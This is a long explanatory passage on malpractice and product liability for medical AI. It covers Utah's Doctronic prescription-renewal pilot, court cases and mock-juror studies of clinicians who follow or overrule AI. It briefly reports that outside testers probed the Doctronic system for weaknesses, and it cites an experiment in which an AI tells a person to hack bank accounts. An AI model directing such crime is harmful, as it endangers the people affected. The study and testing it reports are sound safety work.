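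Etkin and Joralemon expect clinicians to acquire a new duty where chatbots advise patients. If it becomes common knowledge that patients act on such advice and that it can be dangerous, a careful physician may have to ask patients whether they have consulted a chatbot. In one study that Etkin and Joralemon cite, ChatGPT said that a patient could safely take the Covid drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, though the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those, about 7 per cent of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of it. Etkin and Joralemon also note the argument that physicians may one day be negligent for not consulting AI themselves. The duty to ask would add one question at intake, but both duties would fall on the clinician,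 even where the developer made the mistake.

### How rare these cases are

In a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reviewed earlier litigation. They started with about 800 tort cases involving AI or conventional software and found 51 rulings on software that had physically injured someone, inside and outside medicine. The software in those rulings managed care or resources, advised physicians on decisions, or ran inside a device such as a surgical robot. HeartWise resembles the advisory programs, and TruDi resembles the devices. The review predates the current generation of AI tools and is mainly useful for showing how little case law judges had.

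Malpractice claims are harder to count than rulings because insurers hold the files. Troutman Pepper (2024) quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, as saying the organisation was "seeing lawsuits already", but he gave no number.

The FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on its list of products that use AI, according to a Reuters count. Only 115 of them, or about 8 per cent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43 per cent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Neither count measures lawsuits, but the recalls suggest that faults in AI devices often come to light only once hospitals are using them. The FDA is also less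 able than it was to catch these faults beforehand, because about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main review unit for such devices left in early 2025.

### Who bears the loss

Under the Alabama decision on negligence, the clinic and its doctors bear the loss if a jury finds that they were careless. On the evidence in the judgment, that would be fair. They chose a programme meant for older people to screen a young man with a family history of heart disease, and nobody looked at the pictures of his heart. They could have prevented the mistake by sending him to a cardiologist.

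If a jury finds instead that a reasonable family doctor would have trusted the report, the clinicians owe nothing. The patient's widow would then recover only if she could prove the fraud claim, which depends on what her husband read on a website. If that claim failed, nobody would be liable for the report, which HeartWise prepared and the clinic passed on. The licence agreement therefore leaves the loss with the clinicians if they were careless and with the patient if they were careful.

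The Texas cases do not follow Lawton and colleagues' prediction that patients will sue the clinician because it is easier. Ralph was suing the companies and not the surgeon, Dean. In January 2025 her lawyers filed a motion for evidence from Dean that described him as a "nonparty", according to the court record linked in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Fernihough also sued Acclarent and several manufacturers.

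But in Texas, a defendant can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to someone the patient has not sued, such as the surgeon. A defendant whose share of the fault is 50 per cent or less pays only that share, while one with a larger share may have to pay all the damages. Suppose the damages are $1 million. If the jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the maker and 40 per cent on the surgeon, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the maker. If the percentages are reversed, the maker pays $400,000, and the patient loses the other $600,000 unless they can still sue the surgeon.

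The maker therefore has a strong reason to argue that the surgeon should have known where the instrument was. Its best evidence would be its manual and warnings. The patient would have to defend the surgeon's reliance on the screen to recover in full.

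## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has let an AI decide on prescription renewals itself, whereas the software companies in Alabama and Texas could point to a clinician who had the final say. Since January 2026, with the state's written permission, a program built by Doctronic, a company founded in 2023, has renewed prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. The program instructs a licensed pharmacist, who dispenses the drugs.

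The permission comes from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. The office can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product. Although its contract with Doctronic is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing all signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

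### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient who wants a renewal opens an account on Doctronic's website and proves their identity through an outside verification company. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The program reads the drug and dose from the photo, matches the name to the patient and checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the program passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

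The AI then asks what a physician would ask before renewing: what the drug is for, whether it still works, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Complicated cases go to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients can have a free video visit if the AI does not clear their request.

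The drug list in the agreement has 192 entries. Many are low-risk drugs, such as vitamin D and the allergy pill loratadine. Others, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, can do serious harm if the patient's condition has changed.

Patients pay $4 per renewal. According to Medical Economics, Doctronic attributes the fee to the cost of verifying identity and retrieving medical records. That is odd, because the company promised in the agreement to pay for identity verification itself.

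### How many renewals a physician sees

Under the agreement, a physician reviews the renewals of the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Doctronic has publicly described a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement lists the drugs in nine classes. If the company means those classes, its physicians would check 2,250 decisions in advance instead of 250. The agreement requires only 250, so Doctronic could review just that many without breaching it.

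Patients made 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. KUER, a Utah public radio station, published these figures on 22 October, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) repeats them. The founders had told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of people in Utah might use the system in its first year.

Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement between its AI and human doctors, and no adverse events. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes five months of state data that also showed agreement in most cases. High agreement is easy to reach when most requests are reasonable. If doctors would renew 95 of every 100 prescriptions, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95 per cent of the time. The number of unsafe requests the AI caught is a more useful measure.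 The physicians were also reviewing decisions the AI had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. That is about 2 per cent if they reviewed 600 renewals, but the reports do not give the number reviewed. The absence of known harm is also weak evidence of safety. If one renewal in 200 caused serious harm, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of no serious harm in 600 renewals.

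Doctronic's application to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a heart drug.

The state has not yet checked the results independently. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reported that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. Ten volunteer clinicians have since begun reviewing the company's data for the state. About three months after the launch, the office reported no serious safety incidents on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who tried to make the system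 misbehave had found weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm typical users.

### The medical board objects

Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the state's medical board, but the board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who renew without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their health has often changed.

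The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board had only an advisory role. They also told the members that writing a joint letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the intent of the open-meetings law. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

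The state gave a fuller answer in a memorandum of 6 May, which dealt with the information the AI cannot see. The AI can see from Surescripts which drugs a patient has collected, but not the blood tests, blood pressure readings, diagnoses and hospital notes in the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

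The office argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, because doctors covering for colleagues approve batches of refills with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. It also cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record would shut many people out. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and that the company write down the reason if they decline both.

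The comparison suggests that the AI may be no worse than a hurried doctor, but the board complained that refills deserve more care than such a doctor gives them.

The memorandum is also inconsistent about the drug list. The office justified a voluntary approach by arguing that the list already excluded the drugs for which recent clinical data matter most. But it also proposed that patients taking three listed drugs, apixaban, rivaroxaban and the clot-preventing drug clopidogrel, should have current laboratory results on file, and that patients taking chlorthalidone, a listed blood pressure drug, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It now wanted to remove another drug, flecainide, from the list. The objections from the medical and pharmacy boards had improved the pilot, but only after patients had begun using it.

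### The named prescriber

An AI that renews prescriptions would ordinarily be practising medicine without a licence. Under the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce the licence requirement against Doctronic's AI renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms.

Under another clause, the division will not discipline a clinician whom Doctronic employs or contracts with if the clinician relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. The clinician named on the prescription may therefore never have read the request. A renewal probably still needs a clinician's name because federal law, which Utah cannot waive, lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on a licensed practitioner's prescription.

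The division set aside the general rules on unprofessional conduct and the specific rules for several professions, including nurses and physicians. The signed text mistakenly places the physicians' rule in title 59 of the Utah Code, which covers taxes, instead of title 58, but this error is unlikely to decide a case.

The clause protects clinicians who take no action, but not those who review a renewal. The risk to a physician's licence therefore falls as the AI becomes more independent.

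| Stage | What the physician does | Can the state discipline the physician? |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Approves each renewal before release | Yes |
| Next 1,000 patients | Reads each renewal after release | Probably, for a careless review |
| Later patients | Reads 5 to 10 per cent of renewals | Probably, for the ones they read |
| Any stage | Is only the named prescriber | No |

The condition about contact gives named prescribers a reason to avoid pharmacists' calls. A prescriber who takes a call about a renewal has interacted with another health care provider, and so may lose the protection. To avoid this, Doctronic can have other physicians answer the calls, but then pharmacists will not reach the prescriber named on the prescription.

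When Utah announced the pilot, Kirk Cullimore, the senator who sponsored the law behind it, said it reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device" (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). That principle described the first stage, when a doctor approved each renewal, but at the last stage the device decides whether to renew a prescription, and the doctor's only contribution may be a name.

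The agreement works somewhat like a licence for the AI. The office can end it at any time and for any reason, and the company would then lose its protection from the licensing rules. This is faster than disciplining a doctor, and it penalizes the company, which can fix the program. But the office that makes this decision also set up the experiment, and the medical board can only advise.

### What an injured patient could recover

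Suppose a woman takes apixaban, and her kidneys have deteriorated since her last appointment, so the drug builds up in her blood. She doesn't know about her kidneys, so her honest answers to the AI's questions don't reveal the problem. The AI renews her prescription for 90 days, no physician looks at the request, and she has a severe haemorrhage.

The agreement leaves the patient's right to sue intact, because the state gave up only its own enforcement. She could sue the named prescriber as well as Doctronic, and the prescriber would have trouble defending a prescription they never read. She is in a better position against Doctronic than Joshua Sampson's widow was against HeartWise, because HeartWise's contract left the decision to a doctor, while in Utah the AI makes it. The agreement also requires the AI to meet most of the duties of a telehealth provider, which makes it harder for Doctronic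 to argue that it only supplies software.

She would still have to prove that a reasonable doctor would have ordered a kidney test before renewing. Both sides could use the state's memorandum. A patient's lawyer would quote the office's statement that Doctronic was in effect "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure", and the company's lawyer would quote the passage about doctors who approve refills in batches.

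The larger obstacle for the patient is the contract she accepted when she signed up. In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor-patient relationship. It also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At $4 a renewal, her limit would be $200 unless she had more than 50 renewals in six months. Michelle Mello, the Stanford researcher who reviewed earlier court rulings on software, also pointed to these disclaimers as a problem for accountability.

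The state had promised that nothing in the agreement would stop an injured patient from seeking a remedy. That promise does not help her here, because the limit is in her own contract with the company. In May the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to AI renewals. At the end of August, according to Nonalgorithmic, a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that capped damages, denied a physician–patient relationship and required individual arbitration. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the claim instead of a jury, usually without a public ruling that later patients could cite. A court might refuse to enforce such terms against a patient, but she would have to pay a lawyer to challenge them.

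Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy that covers its AI, the first of its kind (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Insurance helps patients because a young company may be unable to pay a large award. But a liability insurer pays only what the company legally owes, so if the cap holds, Doctronic owes $200 and the policy gives the patient nothing more. Otherwise, the payment depends on the policy's limits and exclusions, which news reports do not give.

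The company, which runs the program, also agreed to hold the office and the division harmless, meaning it covers them if someone makes a claim over the pilot. This protects the state but pays nothing to the patient.

### The pharmacist's check

Pharmacists are responsible for checking a prescription for a dangerous dose, an allergy or a clash with the patient's other drugs, and for settling serious doubts with the prescriber before dispensing. Many American courts have refused to extend their duties much further, on the reasoning behind the learned intermediary rule, that the physician weighs a drug's risks for the patient. At the later stages of the Utah pilot, no physician has weighed the risks of the particular renewal. A court could therefore expect more of the pharmacist, or it could decide that a pharmacist may trust an authorisation the state allows.

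Doctronic must mark its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a company physician who has a Utah licence and training in the programme. The pharmacist is in a better position than Florence Evans, the Louisiana nurse who asked doctors who had not written the order, because the company's physician can cancel the renewal or make a new decision. But that physician has never met the patient and has only the AI's log to review. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may know the patient well, but may not know that an AI has renewed the prescription.

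The pharmacist can also refuse the renewal and give an emergency refill instead. Utah allows this without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is non-controlled and the patient is already taking it. The refill covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, which keeps the patient supplied while somebody orders a blood test.

The pharmacist's remaining duty is to check the information they can see. In the apixaban example, a careful pharmacist might notice that the woman had just collected a strong anti-inflammatory drug, which adds to the risk of bleeding, but would not usually know that her kidneys were failing.

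Doctronic's proposal described marking AI renewals as "an additional layer of clinical oversight" by pharmacists. Pharmacists did not sign the agreement, and it does not protect them. The named-prescriber clause covers only clinicians whom Doctronic employs or contracts, and the list of suspended conduct rules omits the pharmacy act. A pharmacist could therefore lose their licence over a renewal when the named prescriber could not.

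A patient's lawyer may also recover more by suing the pharmacist than by suing Doctronic. Utah uses several liability, so each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose the woman's damages are $1 million, and Doctronic is 80 per cent at fault and the pharmacist 20 per cent. The pharmacy, as the pharmacist's employer, would pay $200,000. Doctronic would owe $800,000 without the cap and $200 with it. Her lawyer would then focus on the pharmacist, who would become the moral crumple zone.

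Utah's waivers bind only Utah's regulators, so pharmacies outside the state also face uncertainty. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note from the law firm Quarles, warns that the pilot raises questions for pharmacies that operate across state lines.

### What the patient can find out

Doctronic agreed to log every decision point in its system and make the log available for review, but patients may have trouble getting it. The agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient who wants to know why the AI approved a renewal may therefore have to bring a claim first, as Erin Ralph did in Texas. Asking a clinician will not help much, because at the later stages no clinician makes the decision.

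The company has more duties to the state than to the patient. It must send the office monthly reports, including any complaint or harm it learns of, and a final report that lists incidents of harm and lawsuits. Patients must also be told, before using the service, that they can complain to the office. These duties help the state spot a pattern of mistakes, but they help a single patient less, because a haemorrhage caused by a mistake may look like bad luck to everyone, including the company.

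The log also cannot record information that the AI never had. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found nothing in public materials showing that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In the apixaban example, the log would show a series of correct steps.

### After the first 12 months

The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing, so it was due to end around 24 October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days beforehand, but no published account reports whether it did. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a 12-month pilot that launched in January 2026, which may explain why few people have asked about an extension, but the contract's term began at signing. In mid-November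 Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running. If the office did not extend the agreement, the waivers have lapsed, and the company and its named prescribers would face the ordinary licensing rules for every prescription renewed since.

Utah has approved other companies too. It let Legion Health renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs in a pilot that the Utah Department of Commerce also set at 12 months. Mello warned, when discussing Doctronic, that approving one use of AI soon leads to much wider use than people first had in mind.

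Utah announced several more pilots in October 2026. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among them, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names Nolla and August AI as two of the companies. University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have also signed contracts to test tools and report back, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026). Using outside evaluators addresses one of the main criticisms of the Doctronic pilot, but their value will depend on whether they can see cases that went wrong as well as the companies' summaries.

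Doctronic's AI can only continue a drug that a clinician once chose. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the AI in the acne pilot may issue a patient's first prescription, with a doctor reviewing every case. For now that doctor, like Sergio Rodriguez in Texas, very likely owes the patient a duty. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that the October pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. If human review ended and the state reused the named-prescriber clause for first prescriptions, the pharmacist would be the only licensed person who had considered whether the patient should take the drug.

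## How mock jurors judge clinicians who follow or overrule AI

If the case of the Utah patient with failing kidneys went to trial, jurors would divide the fault between the pharmacist and the company. Few real juries have judged a clinician who worked with AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented lawsuits. In most of these experiments, people judged a doctor more harshly for a mistake made by overruling an AI than for the same mistake made with the AI's support.

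### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the central experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults aged 18 to 89 whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The participants acted as jurors and decided whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes the two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

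Researchers gave mock jurors different versions of a story in which a radiologist always missed an abnormality. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had flagged it. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9 per cent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung cancer case, Bettelheim reports. Both shares were smaller when the AI had missed it too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

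The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. A radiologist who has seen a warning has more reason to look again, and the law judges people on the information they had. But how much more reason depends on how often the warnings are right. When the researchers told jurors the AI's error rate, fewer sided with the patient.

One such figure is the false discovery rate, the share of an AI's flags that are wrong. Suppose software checks 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed, and flags 48 of those 50 along with 50 of the 950 clean scans. Of its 98 flags, 50 are wrong, so the false discovery rate is 51 per cent. A radiologist who overrules 51 flags and is right about 50 of them has done well, but the patient who sues is the one the radiologist got wrong. Jurors who never hear about the other 50 may well think the radiologist ignored a reliable warning.

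Radiologists had a similar problem before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied radiology lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois. He observed that once somebody points out an abnormality on an image, lay jurors can see it too, and they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. In those trials, somebody pointed it out after the harm. An AI flag is worse for the defence because the radiologist could still have acted on it.

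### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. Their second experiment, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case again with 282 participants. In it, a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI had flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The treating physician gave the clot-dissolving drug tPA, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

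Half the mock jurors read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The others read that the radiologist looked at it twice, before and after seeing the AI's flag. The researchers had explained the standard of care to everyone beforehand. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did when the radiologist looked twice. The lower figure is close to the result for radiologists who used no AI.

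Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes mock jurors as almost 50 per cent more likely to side with the patient when the clinician looked only once, but the counts work out to 41 per cent. Because the groups were small, the true gap between them could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points, though it is very unlikely to be zero.

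The radiologist who looked twice missed the bleed both times, so the second look did not help the patient. The jurors seem to have rewarded the visible effort. They may also have thought that a radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer is doing the job properly. Even so, a small majority found against that radiologist. The experiment does not show whether a second look would help when the AI, rather than the radiologist, misses the abnormality.

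### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran an earlier experiment on treatment choice, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, in response to legal scholars who had predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice because courts favour standard care. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. The results held when they included the respondents who failed.

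Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a program called Oncology-AI. The program recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

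*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on experts appointed by the judge, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

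| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' rating of the accepted high dose, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

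Among the Americans in 2020, a doctor's rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether that dose was standard or high. Giving the standard dose rather than the high one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give a fivefold dose and gave the standard one was therefore rated slightly less reasonable than one who followed that advice.

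By 2023 the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points among Americans, about a third as much as in the earlier survey. The drop may reflect changing attitudes to AI, but the second survey also framed the question more explicitly as a lawsuit. In that survey, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the high dose in any of the three groups. Rejecting standard advice was still the worst choice for the doctor.

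The German physicians were more lenient than the American public, by about two-thirds of a point on average. They rated a doctor who gave the high dose on the AI's advice as highly as one who gave the standard dose on its advice. A court that relies on experts like them might therefore give a doctor who follows AI more protection than a jury would.

Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law is unlikely to stop doctors from using AI and may encourage it. Their results don't show whether a hospital is safer without the software, because every doctor in the experiment had it. They also don't show how often doctors would lose in court, because participants rated a decision instead of giving a verdict. But in both lines of research, people forgave a mistake more readily when the doctor and the AI had made it together.

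### Why the blame moves to the clinician

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that this happens because people believe AI is more accurate than it is. The effect of the error rates supports his explanation.

In a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin argued that people see the doctor as controlling how the technology is used. As a result, they wrote in a passage Bettelheim quotes, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They cited research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors and also to know when to override it, but according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), doctors often cannot tell when the AI is wrong or why. A harmed patient can still name the doctor, which makes the doctor a candidate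 for the moral crumple zone.

In earlier surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 plan for a survey in Romania, the public mostly held physicians responsible, while physicians more often named developers and institutions. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's mistake, and another 41 per cent wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

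Some people blame the AI itself, but no court can order it to pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that blame in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They gave each of 199 American participants two of four fictional generative AI accidents, including a weight-loss plan and a deletion of business data. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI. Of the participants, 36 per cent gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

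Three participants began with the same answer in one case, and then each did something different with the AI's 15 per cent.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

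If damages were $1 million and each party owed only its own share, the company would pay $550,000 under the second row and $300,000 under the last. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. Much of this shift was proportional, but in 26 of 95 answers the user or the victim received more than a proportional share.

None of these accidents involved a clinician, but a nurse or pharmacist who acts on an AI's output is the closest counterpart to the user and would be exposed to the same shift. Nguyen and colleagues also showed participants how the percentages they assigned would translate into payments. Participants rarely moved a party across the thresholds at which the law changes who pays. If real jurors behave similarly, a Texas jury will seldom raise a software maker's share above 50 per cent just so that the patient can collect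 in full.

### When the machine gives the order

The radiologists and cancer doctors in these experiments were free to disagree with the AI. None of the experiments includes a nurse or a paramedic whose employer expects them to obey the AI.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, study a closer case, although it involves a crime. They asked 160 people in Britain and the United States to rate the blame each party deserved from 0 to 100. When an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts and the person did it, the person received about 87 and the AI 57. Other participants read that a person told an AI to hack the accounts, and they again gave the person about 87 and the AI 47. People blamed the human more in both roles, apparently because they thought the human had more freedom to choose.

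A licensed worker has a better excuse than the hacker. Robbing a bank account is obviously wrong, but a nurse who gets an alert to start fluids usually has good reason to think they will help. The nurse may also face discipline for refusing. If jurors blame people for having a choice, a nurse's lawyer should show them the hospital's protocol and explain what happens to staff who ignore it.

Naming the company that developed the AI may also reduce the blame on the clinician. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed the person using the AI less when the scenario included a developer who had skipped the safety tests. Their judgement of the AI hardly changed.

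*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a study of control rooms, measures a person's causal responsibility by what they add to the outcome beyond what the automation would have done anyway. By that measure, an operator whose procedure requires them to follow a highly reliable alarm has no responsibility. Participants still tended to assign more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same position. Jurors always judge another person, so they may overestimate how much choice a worker had.

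The measure of zero also assumes that the worker has no information the machine lacks. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had seen the dialysis catheter. If he had given the fluids anyway, jurors could reasonably have blamed him, even though the charge nurse had told him to proceed.

### From survey answers to verdicts

The participants in these studies read a short story on a screen and answered alone. Real jurors see the scan and hear days of testimony, including from experts on both sides, one of whom would probably explain how often the AI is wrong. The stories also leave no doubt that the mistake caused the harm, which patients often fail to prove in court.

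Real jurors also deliberate, which could widen the gap between the groups. Suppose we drew juries of twelve at random from the participants in the *Nature Health* experiment. After one look at the scan, about 94 per cent of juries would start with a majority for the patient. After two looks, about 47 per cent would, and another 22 per cent would be split six to six. If juries usually decided as their initial majority favoured, the 22-point gap between individuals would become a 47-point gap between juries. But deliberation could shrink the gap if one juror persuaded the others that false alarms are common.

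Most malpractice cases settle, so few would reach a jury. The experiments can still matter because lawyers and insurers decide what to offer by predicting what a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University and co-author of the *Nature Health* study, told Penn State that such results help a hospital decide whether to settle, which AI product to buy and how its doctors should work. An insurer that believes jurors punish doctors for disagreeing with AI will probably pay more to settle those claims.

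### What the results encourage clinicians to do

A doctor who knows these results can reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit by accepting the AI's answer, or by ordering more scans, tests or specialist opinions whenever the AI disagrees. The second option is a form of defensive medicine, which is care that protects the doctor from a lawsuit more than it helps the patient. Grayson Baird, who co-authored both radiology experiments, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are now too severe for radiologists, and that patients face anxiety, discomfort and more expensive care as a result.

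In the brain-bleed case, accepting the AI's answer could also injure someone, because a false alarm may keep a patient with an ordinary stroke from getting tPA in time. That patient would struggle to prove that the delay caused harm, as Donna Harvard's husband did in Georgia. A patient who bleeds after a radiologist overrules a correct flag has much clearer evidence. The law therefore makes deferring to the AI look safer for the doctor than it is for patients.

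*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, all of whom feared that relying on AI without thinking could amount to negligence. One also worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected its recommendation might affect their liability. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one doctor expected patients to sue over "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested" and another expected lawyers to use AI output against doctors. Both sources report doctors' fears and include no count of extra tests ordered.

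According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer may later be able to find every flag the radiologist overruled. A written reason for overruling a flag might help the doctor as a second look does, by showing the jury that somebody thought about it, but these experiments didn't test that.

A hospital can reduce the pressure by having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's answer, though they will need time to do it. The *JAMA Health Forum* article also recommends checklists for evaluating AI output, training on simulated cases, and tracking which kinds of AI advice turn out to be right. With those records, the hospital could show a jury its own error rates. The American Medical Association wants legislators to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

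Nurses have fewer ways than doctors to protect themselves from liability because they cannot order a follow-up scan. They can follow every alert or call a physician about each one they doubt, but calling is hardly practical if half the alerts are false alarms, as Elven Mitchell estimated in Modesto.

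## Proposals to move liability away from the clinician

A doctor who writes down a good reason for overruling an AI may still lose a jury trial. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants legislators to change who can be sued. Other proposals would make software developers easier to sue, give the AI its own licence, or direct every claim against the hospital.

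### What the American Medical Association wants

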